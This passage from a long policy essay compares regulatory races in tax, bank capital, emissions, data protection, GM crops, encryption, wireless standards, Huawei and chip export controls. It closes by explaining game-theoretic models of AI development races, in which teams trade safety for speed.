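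But the minimum is weaker than before, because a country that declines to collect it from American companies can now offer them a saving. The package also treats tax incentives more leniently if a company has real activity in the country. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether governments will now compete through such incentives. The OECD has promised to check later whether the arrangement is fair to all members. The history so far shows that a minimum can survive the defection of the most powerful participant if the others gain by continuing to enforce it.

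### A floor for bank capital

Bank regulators agreed on a common minimum much earlier. A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers usually regard it as expensive, so a country that demands more than its neighbours may put its own banks at a disadvantage. Bank failures in one country can also hurt banks elsewhere. After the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries set up a committee in Basel, Switzerland, to cooperate on supervision.

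When Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in 1982, the US Congress pressed regulators to make American banks hold more capital. The banks complained that Japanese rivals, which held less, would undercut them. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard and implied that they could impose it on foreign banks in New York and London. Japan soon agreed to common rules. The Basel accord of July 1988 required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary company loans and $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages.

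Political scientists disagree about the motive for the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital. Ethan Kapstein emphasises the regulators' shared interest in a stable banking system. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about bank bailouts while shifting part of the cost to foreign banks. If they are right, the accord was more a deal imposed by the strongest countries than a solution to a shared problem. It still raised minimum standards, because banks could not easily stop doing business in New York and London.

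A common minimum for bank capital did not end the competition. Banks moved towards assets with low risk weights, and the second Basel accord, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to calculate risk. After the financial crisis of 2008, the third accord raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2 percent to 4.5 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. But the United States delayed the last part of the third accord, and others followed. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version until January 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. That June the European Commission postponed rules on trading risks to the same date, citing the need for a level playing field. These statements link one regulator's delay to another's more directly than most statistical studies can, although delaying part of an accord is much less serious than abandoning the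 minimum.

### The California effect

David Vogel, an American political scientist, described the opposite of a race to the bottom in *Trading Up* (1995). California had severe smog, and in 1967 Congress let it set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell new cars in California, and the market was too large to abandon. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they could sell them elsewhere at little extra development cost. Other states could then copy the limits without waiting for new technology, and federal law allowed this from 1977. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits towards California's.

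The effect can cross borders because firms that already meet a strict rule gain if their competitors must meet it too. In the 1980s German carmakers fitted catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to the cars they sold in America. West Germany pushed for tighter European limits, while France, Italy and Britain, whose carmakers sold less in America, resisted. ICCT (2017), a briefing from a clean-transport research group, describes other markets later adopting similar emission standards.

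Vogel's mechanism needs a large market with strict rules, firms that want to sell there, and usually an alliance at home between those firms and campaigners for stricter protection. It also needs a regulator with the legal power to act, and even a state that can set standards for a continent may depend on the national government's permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions to block three of California's vehicle rules, including one to phase out new petrol cars by 2035. California sued to keep them.

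### The Brussels effect and data protection

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, called a similar process the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and a later book. In her account, EU rules can spread even if no other government copies them, because a multinational company may find it cheapest to follow one strict rule everywhere. This requires a market too valuable to leave, a regulator with the skill and sanctions to enforce its rules, and a product that is difficult or costly to make in two versions. Bradford adds that the rules must be stricter than others, since meeting the strictest rule usually satisfies the rest, and that they must apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as Europe's consumers rather than a company's profits.

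The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right to see, correct and sometimes delete the personal data that companies hold about them. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU, a market of about 450 million. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In 2022, Ireland's regulator fined Instagram €405 million over its handling of children's data.

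A company covered by the GDPR had to find out what personal data it held, build tools for users' requests and train its staff. It could then offer the same rights elsewhere or run separate systems for Europe and the rest of the world. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumers worldwide. Facebook instead moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which put them beyond the law's reach. A company can therefore give users different legal rights by region, even on a service that looks the same everywhere, if the savings are large enough.

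Other governments also copied the GDPR. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018. Japan added safeguards for European data, and in January 2019 the EU recognised its protection as adequate, which allowed companies to send personal data there freely. The prospect of free data transfers gave governments a commercial reason to raise their standards. The GDPR explains only part of the spread of data protection laws, because many countries had adopted them earlier, some modelled on the EU's 1995 directive.

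The GDPR's enforcement was weaker than its rules. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads most cross-border cases. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, partly for its low taxes, and critics have accused the Irish regulator of moving too slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR to reduce costs for European business, which shows that the EU can weaken a strict rule even after the Brussels effect has spread it to other countries.

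### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Farmers in the United States began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops carry added genes that help them survive weedkiller or resist insects. The EU required approval for each type before sale, and it stopped approving new ones in late 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Some countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved. American maize growers estimated their lost sales at about $300 million a year.

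The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. WTO members may choose their own level of protection for human, animal and plant health, but they must base their measures on a scientific assessment of the risks and complete approvals without undue delay. The exporters argued that the EU had imposed a ban without scientific grounds. The EU denied that it had a moratorium and said it was examining each product carefully while the science and its own laws developed.

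In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled mostly for the exporters. It found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications in dispute. It also found that nine bans by six member countries broke the rules, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products and found no dangers that would justify the bans. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe in general or whether the EU may require approval before sale. The EU did not appeal.

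The ruling changed little in European shops. The EU had already ended its general moratorium by resuming approvals in 2004, and had begun to require a label on food if more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient was GM. Many supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own brands because customers disliked them, and a trade court has no power over what customers buy. Approvals were slow because EU governments continued to disagree over them. In 2015 a new law let each country ban growing an approved GM crop on grounds other than safety, and 17 countries soon used it. Canada settled its case in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States requested permission to retaliate but suspended the request.

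The division has never been complete. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and their meat needs no GM label. European rules also influenced what farmers grew elsewhere, though the effect varied by crop. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat after growers in the United States and Canada feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan. Wheat is mostly food for people, and North American farmers export much of it. Maize and soya had large markets at home and as animal feed, so farmers kept planting GM varieties and the market split between GM and non-GM crops.

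The dispute shows that a large market can keep strict rules despite pressure from exporters and even an adverse ruling. But the panel found that some of those rules lacked a scientific basis, so a standard's survival under competition does not show that it is a good one. Markets can also stay divided for decades without either side being safer.

### When standards fell, held or rose

Standards fell most clearly when companies could escape a rule cheaply without losing customers. Countries competed more strongly over tax than over pollution rules, partly because companies can often move profits abroad on paper but would have to physically move a steelworks. Standards also fell more easily when outsiders could not see the change, as with labour inspections and tax deductions. An agreement that fixes the visible part of a standard can therefore shift competition to the parts that are harder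 to see.

Rules on what companies may sell held up better than rules on where and how they operate, because a company that moves abroad must still meet the product rules to reach the same customers. Product standards also rose in other countries when making one version for all markets was cheaper than making two. When separate versions were practical and public opinion differed, as with GM food, governments kept their own rules and the market split.

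Common minimum standards held when participating countries could make it unprofitable for others to stay out. The global minimum tax lets one government collect tax that another leaves uncollected, and the Basel accord on bank capital relied on the market power of New York and London. Both weakened when the United States hesitated or withdrew, because other governments then worried that their own companies would be at a disadvantage.

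AI safety rules could fall into either group. The EU can bar a company from selling an unsafe model in Europe, and whether its AI Act also changes products elsewhere will depend partly on how much it costs to keep a separate European version. But a rule that applies only to sales does not cover a model that a developer trains abroad and uses only inside its own laboratory. The tax and labour studies measure competition for investment and profit, while formal models of AI races deal more directly with a government's fear that a rival will get ahead.

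## How digital markets were divided before generative AI, 1990s to 2022

Digital goods faced unusually few trade barriers in the 1990s. In December 1996, 29 countries and territories agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and telephone equipment, and in 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. China was already blocking some foreign websites, but the same software and hardware could reach customers almost everywhere. Governments that did put up barriers usually cited national security or privacy, but they often had commercial motives too, and it can be hard to tell which mattered more.

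### Weak encryption for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. During the Cold War the United States classed nearly all encryption as a munition. Exporters had to name the final customer and get an individual licence, which could take months. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later ran the controls, wrote in its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) that they were meant to stop exports that might help foreign armies, terrorists or criminals. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also wanted to keep reading them.

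In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with a leading encryption company, RSA Data Security, to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month. Even this weak encryption could have hampered the NSA if widely used, because interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second.

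The limits loosened in steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* details. In the table, "key recovery" means a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key. Banks and some other customers got easier terms throughout.

| Date | Longest key that companies could generally export without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | 56 bits, if the company promised to develop key recovery within two years |
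| 1998 | 56 bits, without the promise |
| January 2000 | Any length, after a technical review |

A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By then, customers expected 128 bits.

Some companies made separate versions for export. Netscape, whose web browser was the most popular of the mid-1990s, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners a weaker one with 40-bit keys. To set up a connection, browsers also used a second, longer kind of key, which the rules limited to 512 bits in export versions (Woodfield, 2015, *FREAK Attack*). Americans had to show they were entitled to the strong version before downloading it, so many settled for the weak one.

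Diffie and Landau argue that the export rules weakened security inside the United States too, although no law restricted encryption there. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, especially when they had to work together, and selling a stronger one at home would have made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version to everyone. This was the California effect in reverse, because the savings from making a single version led companies to adopt the lower standard everywhere instead of the higher one.

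Competition pushed the United States towards allowing stronger encryption, so this was not a race to the bottom. European and Asian companies sold stronger products, and their success gave American industry one of its best arguments for lifting the limits. Congress was also moving towards a law that would have lifted them, and the growth of online shopping made weak security more damaging.

The controls were also becoming harder to enforce. Programmers around the world were sharing source code, the human-readable form of software, and could add strong encryption to an American program after it had left the country. When MIT Press printed the source code of an encryption program as a book, the US government did not try to stop it. In January 2000, new rules allowed exports of encryption with any key length to most customers, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting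 terrorism, though governments still faced tighter limits than private buyers. Six months later, after the EU had freed its own trade in encryption, the United States largely removed the remaining barriers for European and some other allied countries.

Weak encryption outlasted the export rules that created it. Web servers supported it so that export browsers could connect, and many operators never switched it off. In March 2015 researchers announced that this leftover support, together with bugs in several popular browsers, put people with modern software at risk. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted export-grade encryption. Among secure servers at the million most popular web addresses, the share was 9.6 percent. A week later, the addresses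 still at risk included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The higher figure probably overstates how many organisations had made the mistake. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, thought most of the affected sites belonged to content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other firms' websites. These companies could correct many sites at once, and the share soon fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. But SecurityWeek reported that researchers found a related weakness the same year that affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular secure sites. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded from this work that the old export rules had weakened the design of internet security enough to harm users of modern encryption. The scans support that conclusion, although they measured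 how many sites were exposed rather than how many people were harmed.

### China's wireless standard

In 2003 China tried to require all wireless network equipment sold there from 1 June 2004 to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Elsewhere, Wi-Fi, which connects computers by radio, followed standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in the United States. China said Wi-Fi was insecure, which was a fair complaint because researchers had shown in 2001 how to break its original encryption.

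China's method was harder to justify on security grounds. WAPI relied on a secret encryption algorithm, and foreign manufacturers could get access only through one of about two dozen Chinese companies chosen by the government. Cromer points out in *China's WAPI Policy* that these companies were potential competitors, which could charge high prices or demand a foreign firm's own technology in return. The government could instead have licensed WAPI directly to any manufacturer on equal terms. Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check whether WAPI was any safer than Wi-Fi.

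In March 2004 the American chipmaker Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China, and Broadcom, another American supplier, made a similar decision. Three senior members of the US government, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to a Chinese vice premier to object to the WAPI requirement. At a meeting in April, before the deadline, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI based on comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international work on wireless security, according to USTR (2004), the office that negotiates American trade agreements. China probably gave way partly because its computer makers relied on imported chips and sold laptops to countries that used Wi-Fi.

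The United States never brought a case at the WTO, so no panel ruled on whether the requirement was legal. WTO members must base their technical rules on international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Cromer thinks China would have lost, but a challenger would have had to show that Wi-Fi was secure enough. That would have been hard before June 2004, when the IEEE approved a much stronger security standard, 802.11i.

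China then tried to have WAPI adopted as an international standard. In March 2006, only 22 percent of voting members at the International Organization for Standardization supported it, while 86 percent supported 802.11i, according to InformationWeek. Members could support both. Some objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed all of its algorithms. China Daily (2005) had already reported a complaint that "international monopoly forces" were blocking WAPI. After the vote, China asked for the result to be annulled and accused the IEEE of conspiracy and intimidation, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006).

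WAPI returned in a milder form. China had never approved phones that could use Wi-Fi, so foreign manufacturers had to disable it, and the first iPhone officially sold in China, in October 2009, had none. That year Chinese officials told the United States that they would approve Wi-Fi phones that also supported WAPI. American officials complained in the WTO document *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009) that China had not published this rule or notified other members of it. Manufacturers complied, and by 2010 Apple was selling an iPhone with both standards in China. China's policy raised phone makers' costs and left Chinese customers with worse phones for years, but it did not create a separate Chinese market for wireless equipment.

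### Court rulings on data sent to America

The EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries that protect it adequately, and American law did not meet that standard. In 2000 the European Commission therefore approved Safe Harbour, an arrangement that let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance of data held by large internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the government could access it.

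In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down Safe Harbour, which more than 4,000 companies had relied on. It held that laws giving public authorities general access to people's communications violate the essence of the right to privacy, and that Europeans had no way to challenge such access in American courts. The Commission and the United States replaced Safe Harbour in 2016 with the Privacy Shield, which added an American official to handle complaints from Europeans. In July 2020 the court struck down the Privacy Shield too. It found that American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the official was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

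After the second ruling, companies could still send data out of Europe under standard contracts in which the recipient promised to protect it, but they had to check whether the law of the receiving country would allow the recipient to keep that promise. Large companies could pay lawyers to assess this, while a small one might find it simpler to choose a European supplier. In February 2022 Meta warned investors that without a new arrangement it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It never withdrew them, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in July 2023.

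It is hard to see the rulings as industrial policy. A private citizen brought the case, and the Commission, which represents European trade interests, twice defended the arrangement that the court struck down. The barrier came from a conflict between privacy rights and surveillance, and either side could have reduced it by changing its law. Some American critics still called the rulings protectionist and pointed out that European governments also spy on foreigners. The court did hold the United States to a standard that it could not fully apply within the EU, because EU law leaves national security largely to member countries.

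### China's data laws and the spread of localisation

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. It requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as energy, transport and finance networks, to store personal information and "important data" in China. They may send it abroad only if they need to and after a security assessment. In 2021 China added a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law. Rules that came into force in September 2022 extended the assessment to any company that handled the personal information of at least a million people, or that had recently sent abroad the data of 100,000 people. A company had to assess the risks itself before applying to a provincial regulator and the national one for approval, which lasted two years.

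An OECD study, *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), classes these rules among the most restrictive kind, partly because they are vague. "Important data" covers anything that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health, so a company may not know in advance whether it needs permission. In response to the 2017 law, Apple moved the online storage accounts of its mainland Chinese customers to a company owned by the government of Guizhou province in February 2018, and began keeping the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities could then request the data through Chinese courts and police rather than through the American legal system.

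The OECD study gives the most careful worldwide count of laws requiring data to be stored locally. It found 96 such measures in 40 countries by early 2023, about half introduced since 2015. More than two-thirds also banned companies from sending the data abroad. These bans made up about nine in ten of the measures in countries outside the OECD, but only about a third of those in member countries.

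Other counts suggest faster growth. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours free data flows, counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021, according to Help Net Security's *Data-localization policies are spreading rapidly around the world* (2021). An earlier OECD count found only 92 measures in 39 countries by 2021, as techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures* reports. Much of the gap arises because the OECD includes only explicit localisation requirements, not rules that merely make transfers difficult. Its count is better for tracking localisation in the strict sense, but it excludes barriers like the one the European court created.

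Neither count measures how much data stopped crossing borders. A Swedish law requiring companies to keep their accounts in Sweden for seven years counts as one measure, as does an Indonesian regulation covering nearly all kinds of data. The Swedish law is more like an old rule about paper records than a new digital border. Countries also did not all move in the same direction. In 2015, Denmark dropped its local storage rule for company accounts and required only that the authorities could access them, wherever they were.

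Governments often say that localisation keeps data safe, and it can keep data away from a distrusted foreign government. But Del Giovane and colleagues report that it also makes it harder for cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, to share information about security threats across borders. Over 70 percent of firms that answered an OECD and WTO questionnaire doubted or were unsure that localisation helped with aims such as privacy and data security. These firms had an interest in fewer rules, so their opinion is weak evidence about security, though they are well placed to know what the rules cost them.

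### Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company founded in 1987 by a former army engineer, grew into the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives warned that neither Huawei nor its smaller Chinese rival ZTE could be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence. It advised government agencies not to use their equipment and private companies to look for other suppliers. The committee's main complaint was that Huawei had not fully explained its ties to the Chinese government and the Communist Party. The public version of its report did not prove that Huawei had spied on its customers, and Huawei denied that it was a threat.

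The disagreement was largely about whether proof was necessary. A supplier of network equipment updates its software for years, so an inspection that finds nothing today gives limited reassurance about later versions. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also obliges organisations to help with intelligence work. The objection is that the same reasoning would justify excluding almost any foreign supplier, including American ones. Britain had the best evidence on the equipment, because a special centre there had inspected Huawei's code since 2010. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, but said British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

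The United States went from keeping Huawei out of networks to cutting off its supplies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department required companies to get a licence before selling American technology to Huawei, and Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones. A year later the department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying it in September 2020. Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

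The American restrictions on chips also led Britain to ban Huawei from its 5G mobile networks, which shows how one country's export controls can change what another can safely import. In January 2020 the government had decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of the networks. It reversed the decision in July, after its security experts concluded that the American rules would force Huawei to use unfamiliar components that they could not vouch for. Phone companies had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers had also been under strong American pressure, so the technical reason may not have been the only one.

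Removing Huawei equipment was expensive in the United States too, even though the largest phone companies had mostly avoided it. Many small rural companies had bought it because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress created a $1.9 billion programme to pay them to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, calculated in 2022 that the approved work would cost $4.98 billion, so it could initially pay only about 40 percent of each claim. Some companies delayed the work for lack of money, which left the suspect equipment in place. In December 2024, twelve years after the committee's warning, Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion.

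### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. Earlier controls had mostly named particular buyers, such as Huawei, or covered goods for military use. The new controls also applied to civilian companies and universities.

A chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The second matters because training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to work together. Computing power was defined as the number of trillions of operations a chip could perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the threshold was 4,800. The A100, a leading AI chip from the American company Nvidia, could perform 312 trillion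 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. It could also exchange 600 gigabytes of data per second, exactly the second threshold, so it needed a licence.

Other parts of the rules were meant to stop China from making such chips itself. American companies needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory chips, and American citizens and residents needed one to help those factories. The controls also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers and many chips that foreign companies made with American technology. Lam Research, an American equipment maker, expected the rules to reduce its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

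The Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to violate human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. China called the controls an abuse meant to preserve American dominance and complained to the WTO in December. The United States replied that the WTO should not review matters of national security.

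Sullivan's speech is good evidence that a technology race can divide a market. The United States gave up sales in one of its most successful industries to slow a rival, without any dispute over product safety or incompatible rules. It did not weaken any safety standard at the same time, so the controls are not evidence of a race to the bottom.

They did raise the problem that had defeated the encryption rules. Diffie and Landau had noted that a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer looks the same as one that protects a top-secret message. Similarly, a chip that helps design a missile can also train a translation program. In both cases, officials used technical strength as a rough substitute for purpose. Chips are much easier to control than code because only a few factories can make the best ones and nobody can download them. But a fixed threshold again encouraged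 companies to design products just below it. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100 for China that had the same computing power but exchanged 400 gigabytes of data per second instead of 600. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023.

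## Formal models of AI races, 2013 to 2026

A formal model of an AI race specifies who is racing, what each side can choose and what it gains or loses from each outcome. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. The game between two countries with strict or lax rules was one such model. More detailed models let safety vary by degree, so they can show how much of it a competitor would give up and under which conditions it would give up more. Formal models are mainly useful for revealing which assumptions an argument about racing depends on. They do not show that real companies and governments behave this way.

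### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones adapt. In it, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

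A team gets 1 point if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The variable *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *D*. The leader wants as much safety as possible, because its average payoff from winning is simply *s*. But if it goes too slowly, the follower can cut its own safety and overtake. The limit follows in three steps:

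1. To overtake, the follower must set its safety just below *s* − *D*, so its average payoff is just below *s* − *D*.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* being greater than *D*/*e*.

The leader sets its safety at *D*/*e*, the highest level that gives the follower no reason to overtake. If *D* is at least *e*, the leader can choose complete safety. The follower sets its safety at *D*/*e* − *D*, which would let it win if the leader slowed any further.

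With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The follower would then get just under 0.3 by overtaking and exactly 0.3 by losing (0.6 × 0.5), so it stays behind. If the leader tried safety of 0.6, the follower would overtake, because it would get almost 0.4 by doing so and only 0.36 by losing. These results match Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety, which is the gap divided by enmity (*D*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

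The race is therefore most dangerous between bitter rivals of nearly equal ability. A larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, which is one argument for slowing a rival with export controls, though this helps only if the leader uses the lead to improve safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random. The table applies their formulas to an example in which capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1.

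| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams makes a close race more likely. Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger, because a team without it cannot tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. When enmity between teams is low, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

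The model simplifies the race by assuming that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do, that the faster team always wins, and that safety only slows a team down, although in a real market it might also attract customers. Most later models change at least one of these assumptions, and this changes some of the conclusions.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues asked when an AI race needs regulation. They simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start by taking precautions and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work faster and spend nothing on precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

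In a short race with a large prize, the outcome depends mainly on *v*, the factor by which ignoring safety speeds up developers, and *p*, the probability of a setback. If everyone ignores safety, they all finish *v* times as fast but keep their winnings with a probability of only 1 − *p*. When *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, they would do better if everyone were safe. For example, if ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, they would do better if everyone were safe when the risk of a setback is above one third.

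Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk than that to spread. Imagine a developer equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. If it is safe, it shares the prize with a safe opponent and loses to an unsafe one, so it averages a quarter of the prize. If it is unsafe, it beats a safe opponent and shares with an unsafe one, for an average of three quarters, multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). Safety comes out ahead only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78 percent in the example. The results fall into three zones:

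| Risk of a setback (at 1.5 times the speed) | What developers do | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Harmful, because they lose more from delay than from setbacks |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety, though all would gain if all were safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take precautions anyway | None |

In a very long race, the distant prize matters less than the income from each step. Precautions can then become the norm even when the risk is so low that developers would earn more by taking it. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in these conditions.

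These results are more useful for ordinary product failures than for catastrophes. The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. A 30 percent chance of a setback might be acceptable if it only cost a company its profits, but hardly if it meant an epidemic or the loss of control over an AI system. Han and colleagues report that the zones stay the same when competitors share the damage, but this version still leaves out harm to the public.

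The three zones also come from a model in which every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same game on networks. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer, so there was less need for regulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. This seems plausible for AI, where a few laboratories lead development, although the simulation is built on the assumption that others will copy them.

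### Races between states

No authority can impose a common rule on states, and a state that loses a race may fear for its security as well as its income. Stafford and colleagues model this situation with two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and can reach three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

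In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than one in which a state has fallen behind. The trailing state can compete only by using a crude version of the technology, at the limit of its understanding. If it strongly fears losing and the crude version has a fair chance of success, it will gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. After catching up, the state can get the same performance with less risk. But if enmity between the states is moderate, or the crude version would probably fail, the trailing state waits, and the danger rises when it catches up and both states start to use the technology.

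Better safety research can also increase the total risk. In one example, where enmity is 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version before mastering the technology if the disaster risk is above about 20 percent per attempt. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use it at every stage. A discovery that reduced the risk from 22 to 16 percent would therefore make each attempt safer but a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues think something similar could happen with fully autonomous weapons, which major armies have held back partly for fear of terrible mistakes. This is a reason to push safety research further, or to be careful about when to share partial results, rather than to stop it. Between bitter enemies, who may use the riskiest version regardless, even small improvements are more likely to help.

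When their model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues focus on the least dangerous one, so real rivals who coordinate badly could run greater risks. They also assume that each state knows exactly how much the other has learned, which is rarely true of secret weapons programmes.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this last assumption. Performance is still capability minus safety, but because of luck the better performer does not always win. If the first state leads by *k*, its probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 60 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is *D*/*e*, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

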